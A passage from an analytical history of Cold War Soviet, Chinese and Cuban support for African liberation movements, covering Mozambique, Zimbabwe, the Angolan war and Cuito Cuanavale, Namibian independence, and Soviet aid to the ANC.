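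In 1965 delegates meeting at Winneba, Ghana, agreed to hold the next conference in Beijing. Soviet officials feared that they would lose the organization altogether and asked friendly movements for help. Cabral was among the delegates who got the decision reversed at a meeting in Nicosia, Cyprus, in 1967. Delegates there also expelled pro-Chinese groups, and China in effect withdrew. It then funded rivals of the movements Moscow supported, including the PAIGC's rival, FLING, which never became a serious competitor.

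In January 1969 AAPSO held a conference in Khartoum, sponsored mainly by the Soviet Solidarity Committee. It recognized a list of Soviet-backed movements as the only "authentic" representatives of their countries. Tanzania and Zambia, which hosted many of the fighters, refused to attend.

China also reached the movements through military training. Mao's method of guerrilla war began with winning over peasants, which made sense to men from colonies with few industrial workers. Silvino da Luz, a Cape Verdean in the PAIGC who trained in China, told Telepneva that the method suited Guinea-Bissau because most recruits were subsistence farmers. "I was pro-Chinese," he admitted. Chinese instructors also worked in camps in Tanzania, which saved movements the cost of flying every recruit to Asia.

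In October 1970 two Soviet officers, GRU head Petr Ivashutin and General Nikolai Dagaev, attributed China's success in Africa to quick aid on easy terms. They recommended that the Soviet military send advisers faster and match its equipment better to recipients' needs.

### The Tanzania–Zambia railway

China's most expensive offer was a railway for two host states, Zambia and Tanzania. Landlocked Zambia exported copper, and its main railway to the sea ran through white-ruled Rhodesia, so the two countries wanted a line to the port of Dar es Salaam. Western governments and the Soviet Union refused to pay for it. The Americans and Soviets considered it uneconomic, according to the South China Morning Post's *50 years on, Chinese role in Africa's Freedom Railway*.

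China said yes, and the three governments signed an agreement in September 1967. In July 1970, according to TAZARA, the railway's operating authority, China agreed to lend 988 million yuan (about $400 million) without interest. *The TAZARA Railway*, a page on a website about Chinese posters, says the borrowers had thirty years to repay the loan after a ten-year grace period.

If the two countries had drawn the whole loan at once, they would together have repaid about 33 million yuan a year after the first ten years. The Soviet Union usually charged 2.5 per cent interest and required repayment in twelve years. Interest at that rate over this loan's forty-year term would have added about 630 million yuan, almost two-thirds of the amount borrowed.

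The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Assistance in the Construction of the Tanzania-Zambia Railway* puts the railway's length at 1,860 kilometres and lists 320 bridges and 22 tunnels. China sent about 50,000 technicians and workers in all, with up to 16,000 there at one time. About 45,000 Africans worked on the line when construction was busiest. The ministry counts 64 Chinese deaths during construction and later technical work on the railway.

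The loan was more than thirteen times the value the PAIGC put on all the Soviet aid it received before independence, though the loan went to two governments and the Soviet aid was a gift of weapons to a guerrilla army. The railway did little for the war against Portugal because China handed it over only in July 1976, after the war had ended. It gave Zambia a route to the sea that avoided white-ruled territory, although delays on the line and at the port helped persuade President Kenneth Kaunda to reopen the route through Rhodesia in 1978. The railway also strengthened China's friendship with Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, who could decide which Mozambican fighters operated from his country.

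### Mozambique: one movement with two patrons

Exiles in Dar es Salaam founded the Mozambique Liberation Front, FRELIMO, in June 1962 by combining three small parties. Its first president, Eduardo Mondlane, had studied and taught in the United States and had a white American wife. The Ford Foundation gave $99,700 to his school for Mozambican refugees, and the CIA gave him $60,000.

Soviet officials suspected Mondlane from the start, and his critics inside FRELIMO encouraged this suspicion by calling him an American agent. Marcelino dos Santos, a left-wing poet whom the Soviets already knew, defended him. He told a Soviet representative in Cairo that Mondlane could unite the movement while others guided it from within. Telepneva (2017) argues in *Mediators of Liberation* that dos Santos's contacts helped FRELIMO overtake its rivals and helped Mondlane remain its leader.

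Dos Santos also approached China, and met Mao in 1963. When Mondlane followed him to Beijing in early 1964, the Chinese apparently offered aid only if FRELIMO broke with both Moscow and Washington. Mondlane went to Moscow that May and got humanitarian aid and forty places for military training. He thought the Soviets accepted his American connections because these offset Chinese influence. Telepneva doubts that China was yet the main consideration, and gives more weight to the left-wing revolution in Zanzibar in January 1964, which had made East Africa more important to Moscow.

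FRELIMO began its war in September 1964 with about 250 trained men. The Soviet Union supplied weapons and medicine but no cash, and in 1966 it declined to invite Mondlane to its party congress. China, meanwhile, became a major supplier of small arms, money and instructors through Tanzania. Mondlane told his Soviet hosts in November 1966 that he disapproved of China's anti-Soviet tactics but could not say so in public without offending the Tanzanians. Soviet arms continued to arrive, though one official said the supply would remain limited.

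On 3 February 1969 a parcel bomb killed Mondlane in Dar es Salaam. The Portuguese were probably responsible, with African help. During the struggle to succeed him, GRU officers wrote hostile reports on the FRELIMO leaders they were arming. In July Ivashutin described the three leading candidates as petty bourgeois with mistaken Maoist ideas about war. In October his subordinate Aleksandr Predvechnov concluded that none of the leaders was a "consistent" friend of the Soviet Union, and that FRELIMO had always meant to keep Soviet influence out. Ivashutin still wanted to send a military adviser and counter Chinese propaganda, because Mozambique bordered both Rhodesia and South Africa and he thought it too important to leave to Beijing.

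Samora Machel, the military commander who became FRELIMO's president in 1970, made good use of the rivalry between Moscow and Beijing. In 1971 he visited Moscow and Beijing, where Zhou Enlai promised military help. Soviet diplomats noticed that he was trying to get the two governments to bid against each other. He complained to a Soviet general that FRELIMO had received none of the modern weapons he had seen on display in Moscow. The first Grad-P rocket launchers arrived in 1972, and Soviet specialists taught Mozambicans to use them at a camp in Tanzania. Machel praised these instructors but asked that his men in the Soviet Union spend more time on the launcher and less on other classes, including political ones. In 1973 Moscow decided to send Strela-2 missiles too, but FRELIMO did not use them until April 1974, the month of the Lisbon coup.

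Telepneva thinks these deliveries came mainly because FRELIMO's war had spread beyond the far north. She also writes that the leadership used its relations with Beijing to obtain Soviet support. Both explanations are plausible, since military progress made FRELIMO look worth arming and the Chinese presence helps explain why the GRU wanted to give more to leaders it considered anti-Soviet.

FRELIMO could bargain in this way largely because of Nyerere. He supported no other Mozambican movement, so any patron that wanted influence over the war from Tanzania had to deal with FRELIMO. China funded COREMO, a breakaway group based in Zambia, but COREMO never threatened FRELIMO's position. In June 1975 Portugal handed Mozambique to FRELIMO alone.

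### Zimbabwe: two patrons and two armies

Black nationalists in Rhodesia were divided before either the Soviet Union or China committed itself. In August 1963 some leaders of the Zimbabwe African People's Union (ZAPU), including Ndabaningi Sithole and Robert Mugabe, rejected Joshua Nkomo's leadership and formed the Zimbabwe African National Union (ZANU). In 1964 ZAPU was still sending recruits to both countries. Dumiso Dabengwa, later ZAPU's intelligence chief, recalled in The Chronicle's *Independence* that one group went to the Soviet Union for military training that year and another to China, while he took five men to Moscow to study intelligence work.

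The division between the two parties then hardened. Moscow supported ZAPU, which had close ties with South Africa's African National Congress, another Soviet ally. The Khartoum conference endorsed ZAPU as Zimbabwe's authentic movement. Beijing became ZANU's main patron. The two parties recruited, trained and supplied separate armies, and African governments repeatedly tried and failed to unite them. In 1976, when the host states put men from both armies into joint camps in Tanzania, ZANU fighters killed dozens of ZAPU fighters.

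The Soviet Union and China were only partly to blame for the divisions in Zimbabwe's liberation movement. In 1970 one group of ZAPU's exiled leaders kidnapped another, and in 1974 ZANU commanders rebelled against their own leadership. But because each party had its own supply of weapons, neither had to compromise with the other to keep fighting.

ZANU and ZAPU also prepared for different wars. ZANU's lightly armed guerrillas moved among villagers and held political meetings at night. ZAPU had guerrillas too, but in the late 1970s it built up regular battalions in Zambia with Soviet equipment for an eventual invasion. ZAPU used Soviet missiles to shoot down two Rhodesian airliners, in September 1978 and February 1979. The attacks killed civilians and, according to the Wilson Center's history of the negotiations, left white Rhodesians with a lasting hatred of ZAPU.

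ZANU, China's client, gained its greatest advantage from Mozambique. FRELIMO, which fought partly with Soviet weapons, let ZANU's fighters use the areas it controlled in the early 1970s, and after Mozambique's independence it opened the long border with Rhodesia to them. This gave ZANU a better route into Rhodesia than ZAPU had, since ZAPU had to send most of its men across the Zambezi from Zambia.

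Britain brokered a settlement in London in December 1979. Scarnecchia (2013) argues that the British, under American pressure, hurried the agreement and the election to prevent further Soviet and Cuban involvement. If so, Soviet support for ZAPU helped bring about majority rule even though ZAPU did not win power. In the February 1980 election, Mugabe's party took 57 of the 80 seats open to black candidates, and Nkomo's took 20.

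ZANU had a larger base than ZAPU, because most of the population spoke Shona and ZAPU was strongest in the Ndebele-speaking southwest. *The 1980 Elections and the First Years of Independence* (Scarnecchia, 2023) also describes violence and intimidation by the nationalist parties, especially ZANU. Dabengwa says in the South African History Archive's *1980 elections* that the British governor promised to exclude votes from areas where ZANU broke the ceasefire but counted them anyway. Intimidation probably increased Mugabe's majority, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result because his lead was so large.

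China established relations with Zimbabwe on the day of its independence, 18 April 1980, while the Soviet Union had to wait until February 1981. Moscow had refused to arm ZANU in the late 1970s, even as ZANU's chances improved. Soviet officials had chosen ZANU's older rival because they knew and trusted its leaders, which was a poor way to judge which party could reach the most villages or win the most votes. China's better choice involved some luck, since ZANU had turned to Beijing partly because Moscow already backed its rival.

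ZAPU's supporters suffered most from the division. In 1982 the new government said it had found weapons hidden on ZAPU properties and used this to justify a campaign against the party. Over the next few years an army brigade trained by North Korea killed thousands of civilians in the southwest, with many estimates as high as 20,000.

### Did competition bring more than it cost?

Competition clearly gave some movements a better hearing. Ivashutin's recommendations and Machel's new weapons suggest that it also improved Soviet offers, though it was only one influence on them. Soviet aid to the PAIGC grew after Beijing broke with Cabral, when it should have shrunk if fear of China had been Moscow's main reason for arming liberation movements. Telepneva attributes much of the Soviet commitment to personal ties, the politics of the host states and the persistence of the African leaders.

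The quarrel also aggravated disputes within movements. In December 1963 racist attackers in Kiev beat a student from Guinea-Bissau. Some of his fellow students then denounced the Soviet Union and Cabral, objecting to the number of Cape Verdeans among the PAIGC's leaders. They could use Chinese arguments about race to make both complaints sound respectable. The PAIGC suspended their scholarships. African students in China reported discrimination too, and many left after a beating there in 1962, so admiration for Mao did not necessarily come from better treatment.

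Mozambique and Zimbabwe suggest that a movement could benefit from the rivalry when it had no serious competitor. FRELIMO had none, and its main host state would not support one, so China and the Soviet Union could each gain influence only by offering FRELIMO more. Tanzania and Zambia hosted both Zimbabwean parties, so a patron could respond to its rival's gains with one party by arming the other. This was useful to the patron, but it left Zimbabweans with two headquarters, two supply systems and eventually two armies. The extra weapons probably did not make up for this division for Zimbabweans as a whole, though each party was stronger than it would have been without a patron.

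### China turns towards Washington

China had weakened its position by the time competition for FRELIMO was at its height. During the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign from 1966 against supposed enemies within the party, China recalled most of its ambassadors and pressed movements harder to break with the Soviet Union. In 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their common border. Chinese leaders came to see the Soviet Union as a greater danger than the United States and began secret talks with Washington. China took its seat at the United Nations in 1971, and President Richard Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972.

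For a few years this made China more active in Africa. It restored its embassies and courted movements it had shunned, which is partly why Machel received such a warm welcome in 1971. But its friendship with Washington weakened its old argument against Moscow. In February 1973 the Soviet ambassador in Tanzania reported that officials there were disappointed with Chinese weapons and worried that Beijing's priorities had changed. He naturally wanted to report a Chinese setback, but Tanzania did turn to the Soviet Union for air defences.

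Moscow was improving its own relations with Washington at the same time, and signed an arms control treaty in 1972. But it kept arming liberation movements, contrary to what Beijing had predicted for a decade. China increasingly chose its African friends by their hostility to the Soviet Union. In Angola it helped the MPLA's rivals, which the CIA and South Africa also supported by 1975, and many African governments found that hard to forgive.

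## What did Soviet arms and Cuban troops achieve in Angola and Namibia?

When the Portuguese dictatorship fell in April 1974, Angola had three liberation movements, which fought one another as well as the Portuguese. None was dominant, unlike the main movements in Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique. Portugal agreed to leave on 11 November 1975, so the foreign weapons and soldiers that arrived that year helped decide who would govern Angola, not whether it would become independent. In neighbouring Namibia, which South Africa ruled, independence was at stake. South Africa gave up the territory under a settlement that also required Cuba to withdraw its troops from Angola.

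### Three movements and their backers

| Movement | Leader | Strongest support in Angola | Main foreign backers in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular Movement for the Liberation of Angola (MPLA) | Agostinho Neto, a doctor and poet | Luanda, the capital, and the Mbundu people around it | Soviet Union, Cuba, Yugoslavia |
| National Front for the Liberation of Angola (FNLA) | Holden Roberto | The Bakongo people of the north | Zaire, United States, China, South Africa |
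| National Union for the Total Independence of Angola (UNITA) | Jonas Savimbi | The Ovimbundu people of the central highlands | South Africa, United States, Zambia |

The FNLA looked the strongest in 1974. Mobutu gave Roberto bases in Zaire, formerly the Congo, where Chinese instructors trained FNLA soldiers. UNITA had only about 1,500 trained men. Savimbi had worked with the Portuguese army against the MPLA in 1972, according to documents published by a Paris magazine. He called them forgeries, but Telepneva considers them genuine.

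The MPLA had a large following in the capital but almost no working army. Early in 1974 the Soviet Union suspended its aid because Neto had quarrelled with one of his commanders, Daniel Chipenda, and the movement had split. Soviet officials pressed the two men to reconcile. Chipenda then moved to Zaire and allied himself with Roberto. Moscow regarded Zaire's president, Mobutu, as an American client, so it sided with Neto.

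Neto also had friends among the left-wing officers now running Portugal. On 1 December 1974 he told a Soviet ambassador that these officers had secretly promised the MPLA the use of military airfields, roads and vehicles in Angola. Neto's word is the only evidence of a formal deal. But a month earlier Portuguese troops had helped the MPLA take the main town of Cabinda, an oil-rich Angolan territory separated from the rest of the country by a strip of Zaire.

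Georgii Kornienko, a senior official in the Soviet Foreign Ministry, feared that arming the MPLA would endanger arms control talks with the United States. He recalled that the Politburo, the party's top committee, at first agreed only to political and some material support. A few days later the International Department proposed a limited supply of weapons, and Foreign Minister Gromyko reluctantly signed the proposal.

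### From power-sharing to civil war

On 15 January 1975 Portugal and the three movements signed the Alvor Agreement. It set up a joint transitional government and a joint army, with elections due in October. But it let each movement keep as many of its own soldiers as it liked, and the movements went on recruiting and importing weapons.

A week later the US National Security Council approved $300,000 for Roberto. On 30 January the Soviet ambassador in Congo-Brazzaville, the former French colony north of Zaire, told the MPLA that Moscow would send it free weapons. The first shipment reached Luanda on 18 March. The ambassador had started arranging a delivery route in early December, and no Soviet weapons had arrived when Washington approved its grant, so neither superpower was simply reacting to the other.

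Soviet officials hoped that these arms would keep the MPLA as strong as the FNLA until Portugal left. But at the end of April, fighting spread through Luanda. Petr Evsiukov, the official who had handled Cabral's requests in Moscow, was in Luanda for the May Day parade and spent the night on his hotel floor to avoid stray bullets. His delegation reported that the Portuguese would not keep the peace and recommended more aid. By mid-July the MPLA had driven the FNLA out of the capital.

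The MPLA depended on its host, Congo-Brazzaville, to let supplies through, but the country's president, Marien Ngouabi, wanted to take over Cabinda and disliked Neto. Ships carrying Soviet, Algerian and Yugoslav weapons had trouble getting permission to dock at the Congolese port of Pointe-Noire until August, when Ngouabi relented.

On 18 July the United States began a much larger covert programme. The CIA flew weapons to Zaire, whose army passed arms on to the FNLA, and it also supported UNITA. President Gerald Ford approved $14 million at first, and the total reached $31.7 million by late November. Africa Is Country's *Henry Kissinger’s Angola* (2023) reports that senior officials in three departments had advised against the operation. It argues that Secretary of State Henry Kissinger pushed it through because he feared that another defeat after Vietnam, where communist troops had taken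 Saigon in April, would damage American prestige.

South Africa's leaders feared that an MPLA government would give bases to the South West Africa People's Organization (SWAPO), which was fighting South African rule in Namibia. In July the South African government approved 20 million rand in weapons and supplies for the FNLA and UNITA, whose leaders promised to keep SWAPO out. In August its troops occupied the Calueque dam, just inside Angola, and on 14 October it invaded. A column of about 1,000 men, including Chipenda's followers, drove up the coast at 60 or 70 kilometres a day.

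Cuba was slow to act. Che Guevara had met Neto in 1965, and Cuban instructors had trained MPLA guerrillas for a time. But when Neto asked Havana in early 1975 for $100,000 to move weapons from Tanzania, he waited six months for it. In August he asked for about 100 military instructors. Fidel Castro sent 480 to set up four training centres, along with 12,000 rifles for the recruits. The rifles were Czech because Cuba had promised Moscow not to pass on Soviet weapons without permission.

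### The battle outside Luanda

Cubans first fought on 23 October, when about 40 of them helped 1,100 defenders hold a position north of Luanda against 3,500 of Roberto's and Mobutu's soldiers. The South Africans, a much more serious enemy, defeated MPLA troops and Cuban instructors on 2 and 3 November on the road to Benguela, a port some 400 kilometres south of Luanda. The MPLA asked Cuba for troops, and on 4 November Castro decided to send them.

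The Soviet government still hoped that Africans could settle the war. In late October the KGB told one of its officers, Oleg Nazhestkin, to fly to Luanda and advise Neto to make peace with Roberto and Savimbi. When Nazhestkin changed planes in Brazzaville, he received new orders to tell Neto that Moscow would recognize an MPLA government on independence day. The PAIGC sent experienced commanders from Guinea-Bissau to help defend Luanda and operate Strela-2 missiles.

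Roberto wanted to be in the capital before the Portuguese left. On 10 November he attacked along a narrow road between marshes at Quifangondo, against the advice of South African officers who pointed out that the defenders held the hills above it. About 120 Cuban special forces soldiers supported the MPLA there. Three days earlier, a Cuban ship had brought them Soviet BM-21s from Pointe-Noire. These trucks fire salvoes of 122-millimetre rockets, and their bombardment broke the attack. The last Portuguese troops sailed away, and Neto proclaimed independence on 11 November.

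The Cubans then turned south. They blew up a bridge to block the coast road, and in late November they ambushed a South African column at Ebo. They lost a battle at another bridge on 12 December but regrouped before the South Africans could get much farther. A week later the US Senate voted to end funding for the covert programme. South Africa decided on 23 December to withdraw, and its last troops left in March 1976.

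The MPLA's rivals also lost their foreign supporters because of South Africa's part in the war. In December 1975 the Chinese vice-premier, Deng Xiaoping, told Ford that South African involvement was the "primary problem", according to a conversation released in the National Security Archive's *Secret Cuban Documents on History of Africa Involvement* (2002). By mid-February 1976, most African states had recognized the MPLA government.

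Cuban soldiers and Soviet rockets almost certainly saved Luanda. The MPLA had held off Roberto in October with only a few Cuban instructors, and might have held him off again, but nothing in its record suggests that it could have stopped the South African army without help.

### Did Moscow send the Cubans?

The Ford administration called Cuba a Soviet proxy and said South Africa had invaded in response to Cuban troops. Three historians have since studied records from different archives. Westad, in *Moscow and the Angolan Crisis, 1974-1976*, used papers of the Soviet party's International Department. Gleijeses, in *Havana’s Policy in Africa, 1959-76*, used Cuban files that nobody outside the government had seen. Telepneva later found the Soviet ambassador's reports of his conversations with Castro in the first week of November.

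All three reject the theory that Cuba acted as a Soviet proxy, but they disagree about dates and aircraft. Westad writes that in August Castro sent Leonid Brezhnev a plan to deploy Cuban troops. In his account, Brezhnev refused to transport them, but Castro sent them anyway, and combat units were in Angola by early October. Gleijeses finds that Cuba had only instructors there until 9 November, when 158 special forces soldiers landed.

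The ambassador's reports support Gleijeses on the main point. On 3 November Castro told the ambassador that Cuba had about 500 officers training the MPLA's soldiers and joining some operations. On 5 November he said he had decided to send regular troops. According to Telepneva, the first plane had left on 4 November. Westad probably mistook the instructors for combat troops, since the three ships that brought most of the instructors docked between 5 and 11 October.

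This evidence is strong because it comes from the Soviet side, whereas Cuban officials chose which papers Gleijeses could copy and had an obvious interest in showing that Castro had acted on his own. Kornienko also remembered that the Soviet leadership learned of the flights by chance, when Cuba sought landing rights in Guinea. The heads of the KGB and the Defence Ministry drafted a letter asking Castro to stop, but the planes had already left.

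Westad also writes that Soviet aircraft carried Cuban soldiers before independence. Gleijeses dates the first such flight to 9 January 1976 and says the Cubans had used their own ships and ageing airliners until then. The flights seem to have begun closer to his date. An American consul in the Azores reported long-range Soviet-built Il-62s carrying Cubans in the last ten days of December, and a Soviet interpreter in Luanda remembered them arriving almost every night.

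The Soviet Union led until the summer of 1975, arming the MPLA when Cuba was doing almost nothing. Castro himself decided to send troops, which turned Soviet aid into a war with South Africa, though he must have expected Moscow to support him once his men were fighting. Moscow did so on 16 January 1976, when it promised the Cuban troops in Angola weapons worth 35 million roubles, more than the PAIGC had received in military aid during its entire war.

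The Soviet and Cuban governments sometimes preferred different Angolan leaders. In May 1977 Cuban tanks helped to stop an attempt to overthrow Neto by Nito Alves, an MPLA politician whom Soviet officials favoured.

### How the commitment grew

In May 1976 Raúl Castro, Cuba's defence minister, told Soviet generals that he expected almost 15,000 Cubans to leave Angola by the end of October. Many left, but South Africa rearmed UNITA and sent its own troops back across the border, and the Cuban force began to grow again. The figures up to 1985 come from the CIA's *Estimated Strength of Cuban Military Contingent in Angola* (1985), and the last figure is a State Department estimate in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988).

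| Year | Cuban military personnel in Angola |
|---|---|
| 1975 | 3,000 |
| 1976 | 20,000 |
| 1977 and 1978 | 15,000 |
| 1979 and 1980 | 20,000 |
| 1981 | 25,000 |
| 1982 | 27,000 |
| 1983 | 30,000 |
| 1984 and 1985 | 35,000 |
| June 1988 | 50,000 |

The CIA may have missed many of the first Cuban troops to arrive. Gleijeses later estimated the Cuban force of 1975–76 at 30,000, which fits Raúl Castro's plan to withdraw 15,000 better than the American figure does.

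Between 1976 and 1988, the Soviet Union sent the Angolan army and the Cubans weapons worth a total of 3.4 billion roubles, more than 130 times its military aid to the PAIGC. Telepneva puts the number of Soviet advisers at around 1,000 at any one time, but General Konstantin Kurochkin, who led them from 1982 to 1985, remembered about 2,000. *The USSR and Southern Africa during the Cold War* (Shubin, 2008) cites Russian military historians who count nearly 11,000 Soviet advisers and specialists in Angola up to 1991, including 107 generals and admirals. Shubin helped run Soviet relations with the liberation movements, and he writes partly to defend the Soviet officers' reputation.

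Soviet and Cuban commanders often disagreed about how to fight. When South Africa attacked in December 1983, Fidel Castro advised the Angolans to pull their southern brigades back to where Cuban aircraft could protect them. Kurochkin wanted them to stay in their well-prepared positions. Moscow sent General Valentin Varennikov, who praised Castro's "wise idea" but changed it into a plan for several lines of defence between the front and the Cuban bases. The next year Kurochkin said UNITA now fought like a regular army, with battalions and artillery, while the Cuban commander insisted it was still waging a guerrilla war. José Eduardo dos Santos, who became Angola's president when Neto died in 1979, listened to both and called off the operation that Kurochkin was supporting.

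### SWAPO and the war for Namibia

South Africa had taken Namibia, then called South West Africa, from Germany in the First World War and ruled it under an international mandate. The UN General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966, and SWAPO began its armed struggle that year. Its fighters had to enter from Zambia through a narrow strip in the far northeast, because Portugal held the rest of the northern border. The MPLA's victory opened that border, where most of SWAPO's supporters lived. SWAPO moved its camps to southern Angola, and the Soviet Union armed and trained its men there.

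Soviet and Cuban help gave SWAPO a base in Angola for its war in Namibia. South Africa responded with raids and invasions, which kept the Cubans in Angola. SWAPO could plant mines and ambush patrols, but it never held territory inside Namibia. In 1978 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 435, a plan for a ceasefire and elections under UN supervision. South Africa accepted the plan in principle but delayed carrying it out, and the Cuban presence gave it a reason to do so. From 1981 the United States supported South Africa's demand that the Cubans leave Angola first.

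### Who won at Cuito Cuanavale?

In 1987 the Angolan army, with Soviet advisers, marched on UNITA's strongholds in the remote southeast. South African troops stopped it that autumn and inflicted heavy losses. The survivors fell back towards the small town of Cuito Cuanavale, which had an airstrip. South African and UNITA forces shelled the town for months and attacked the positions east of it several times, the last time on 23 March 1988. Cuban reinforcements helped the Angolans hold the town.

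Castro blamed the Soviet advisers for the failed offensive and said they had thought they were fighting the Battle of Berlin. Shubin finds this unfair, partly because Castro then assembled about 1,000 tanks of his own. But he accepts that the Soviets probably underestimated the risk that South Africa would intervene in force.

South African generals have argued that they won. They say they set out to save UNITA and did so, and that they never meant to take the town. By their own count, they lost 31 men, against several thousand on the other side. Gleijeses (2013) calls the battle a Cuban and Angolan victory and says his later research in South African archives supports this.

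The two sides are partly describing different battles. South Africa clearly won the fighting of 1987, and UNITA survived because of it. South Africa's attacks in early 1988 failed. Even if it did not want to take the town of Cuito Cuanavale, it wanted to clear the ground east of the Cuito River and could not.

Castro's next move did more to change South Africa's position. While the South Africans were busy in the southeast, he sent a large force with modern fighters and air defences towards the Namibian border in the southwest. By his account, it grew to 40,000 Cubans and 30,000 Angolans, alongside SWAPO fighters. South Africa had occupied the Calueque dam in 1975. On 27 June 1988, after South African guns had shelled Cuban troops, Cuban aircraft bombed the dam and killed about a dozen South African soldiers.

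### Why South Africa left

South Africa had joined American-mediated talks with Angola and Cuba in May, while this force was moving south, and South African troops left Angola by the end of August. The three governments signed the New York Accords on 22 December 1988. South Africa agreed to carry out Resolution 435, and Cuba agreed to leave Angola in stages. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Cuban Troops Start Pullout From Angola*, Cuban troops had to be north of the 15th parallel, about 150 miles from Namibia, by 1 August 1989, and half of them had to leave Angola by 1 November. The rest had to leave by the middle of 1991.

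Nelson Mandela credited Cuba's 1988 success with hastening the end of apartheid, according to Jacobin's *Cuba’s Role in Angola Changed the Course of African History* (2025). On Namibia, Telepneva similarly argues that the changed military balance pushed South Africa into the talks. The timing supports her, since South Africa had put off Resolution 435 for ten years and then gave way within months of facing a Cuban army on the border. An international arms embargo made it hard for South Africa to replace lost aircraft, so a longer war against Cuban fighter aircraft would have gone badly for it.

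But the Cuban troops were less of a threat to Namibia than they looked. Anatolii Adamishin, the deputy foreign minister who handled the talks for Moscow, said that Cuba had agreed with the Soviet Union not to cross the border and to keep this secret. South African planners therefore had to allow for an invasion.

South Africa had other reasons to settle. The war was expensive, foreign banks had stopped lending to the country in 1985, and the United States and other countries had imposed sanctions. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to reduce Soviet commitments abroad, so South Africa had less reason to fear a communist advance through southern Africa. The accords also gave South Africa the Cuban withdrawal it had demanded since 1981, and the African National Congress had to move its camps out of Angola. The Cuban advance of 1988 made the war more dangerous for South Africa and best explains why it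 settled that year. The Cuban withdrawal then allowed the government to present the settlement at home as a success.

The settlement nearly collapsed on its first day, 1 April 1989, when SWAPO fighters crossed from Angola and South African forces killed about 300 of them. The elections went ahead that November. SWAPO won 57 per cent of the vote and 41 of 72 seats, too few to write the constitution alone. Namibia became independent on 21 March 1990.

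### The dead

About 350,000 Cubans served in Angola, according to Pambazuka News' *Angola/Cuba* (2005). The Cuban government says that 2,077 Cubans died on all its missions in Africa from the early 1960s to 1991. The Washington Post's *Cuban Troop Death Toll Put at 1,500 in Africa* (1978) reported an American intelligence estimate that about 1,000 Cubans had died in Angola and 500 in Ethiopia by July of that year. If both figures were right, fewer than 600 Cubans died in the next thirteen years, which included the heaviest fighting. The Cuban figure may therefore be too low, but the American estimate may equally have been too high.

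Nobody counted the Angolan dead, but a common estimate is that the civil war killed about 500,000 people by 2002, many of them through hunger and disease, and drove some four million from their homes. Both armies mined fields and roads, and the mines kept killing farmers after the fighting stopped. The MPLA also killed thousands of its own members and other suspects after the 1977 coup attempt.

Foreign patrons did not create the conflict. The movements had been rivals since the 1960s, and street fighting killed about fifty people in Luanda in November 1974, months before the first Soviet shipment. But outside supplies let both sides keep fighting after defeats that might otherwise have destroyed them. Without those supplies, the MPLA would probably have lost Luanda to South Africa in 1975, and UNITA might not have survived 1987.

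The New York Accords did not cover the war between the MPLA and UNITA, and the United States kept aiding Savimbi. The last 2,910 Cuban soldiers left in May 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cuba to Pull Its Last Troops Out of Angola 36 Days Ahead*, and the two Angolan sides signed a peace agreement that month. Savimbi lost the 1992 election and went back to war. The government now paid for its weapons with oil, and UNITA with diamonds. They fought, with interruptions, until government troops killed Savimbi in February 2002.

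## Did the aid make liberation movements dependent on Moscow?

A movement can need a patron without obeying it, though people arguing about Soviet aid often treat need and obedience as the same. Angola's government could hardly have survived without Soviet weapons, yet its president called off an offensive that the chief Soviet adviser supported.

South Africa's white government told its voters that the liberation movements were tools of a "total onslaught" directed from Moscow. In *Cold War Liberation*, Telepneva argues that the Africans she studied were "agents of their own liberation", a phrase that Kona's (2024) review treats as the book's main lesson. Shubin, a former Soviet official, denies that there was any patron-client relationship.

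| Evidence | If Moscow controlled the movements | If their leaders used Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | Leaders obey Soviet orders that harm their own movement | Leaders refuse, and the aid continues |
| Leadership | Moscow removes leaders it dislikes | Moscow has to work with whoever the movement chooses |
| After the aid ends | Leaders drop policies they adopted to please Moscow | Leaders keep the policies they believed in |

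Dependence is hard to detect when patron and client want the same thing, because agreement then looks the same as obedience. When they disagreed, the clients often got their way. Cabral rejected his advisers' battle plans and kept receiving weapons, and Castro sent troops to Angola without asking Moscow. The clearest case of a movement giving way came at Geneva in 1954, when the Viet Minh made concessions on Laos and Cambodia.

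### What the African National Congress received

South Africa's African National Congress (ANC) is a good test case because it took Soviet aid for thirty years, had a communist party as its closest ally and outlived the Soviet Union. Black South Africans founded the ANC in 1912, and the government banned it in April 1960, less than three weeks after police killed at least 69 unarmed protesters at Sharpeville.

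In South Africa, the first Soviet money went to the African National Congress's ally, the South African Communist Party (SACP), which had worked underground since the early 1950s. Two of its leaders visited Moscow in July 1960, and the party received $30,000 that year. Myburgh's *The SACP's secret Moscow papers* reports that the historian Tom Lodge thinks this money probably paid for Liliesleaf, the farm at Rivonia near Johannesburg where police captured much of the underground leadership in 1963.

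Soviet aid to the ANC grew after Oliver Tambo, who led the organization in exile, visited Moscow in April 1963. According to official figures cited by Shubin, it totalled 61 million roubles from 1963 to 1990, including 36 million in military equipment and 16 million in civilian goods. Most of the rest paid for training. The arms included several thousand Kalashnikov rifles, 6,000 pistols, 90 Grad-P rocket launchers and more than 40 Strela missile launchers. On average, the ANC received about 1.3 million roubles' worth of military equipment a year, while the PAIGC had received about 1.8 million in military aid for a war in a much smaller country.

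The ANC's armed wing, Umkhonto we Sizwe ("Spear of the Nation", or MK), sent 328 recruits to a military college in Odessa between 1963 and 1965. *Russia and South Africa* (Arkhangelskaya, Sidorov and colleagues, 2021) quotes the college's report on 163 of them. Thirty could not read, and some classes needed two interpreters, one from Russian into English and another from English into an African language. The commanders complained of drinking and rudeness. One cadet told them their orders were worse than those of Hendrik Verwoerd, South Africa's prime minister. Some cadets in the previous year's group had openly defended Chinese views against Soviet ones.

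Shubin believes well over 2,000 ANC members had military training in the Soviet Union. But in an interview with O'Malley (*Shubin, Vladimir*, 2002), he estimated that only about 1,000 South Africans had stayed there for a month or more, because many came two or three times.

The ANC depended most on Moscow in 1969, when Tanzania closed the camps of Umkhonto we Sizwe, the ANC's armed wing, and no other African country would take the fighters. The Soviet Union housed them for two or three years. Filatova concludes in *The ANC and the Soviets* that without the Soviet Union there would have been "no Umkhonto to speak of". She also says that the Scandinavian countries gave the ANC more money than Moscow did, but restricted how it could spend the grants and gave nothing to Umkhonto. Moscow did not ask for accounts. The ANC therefore relied on the Soviet Union for weapons and refuge, but not for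 its whole budget.

### Who chose armed struggle?

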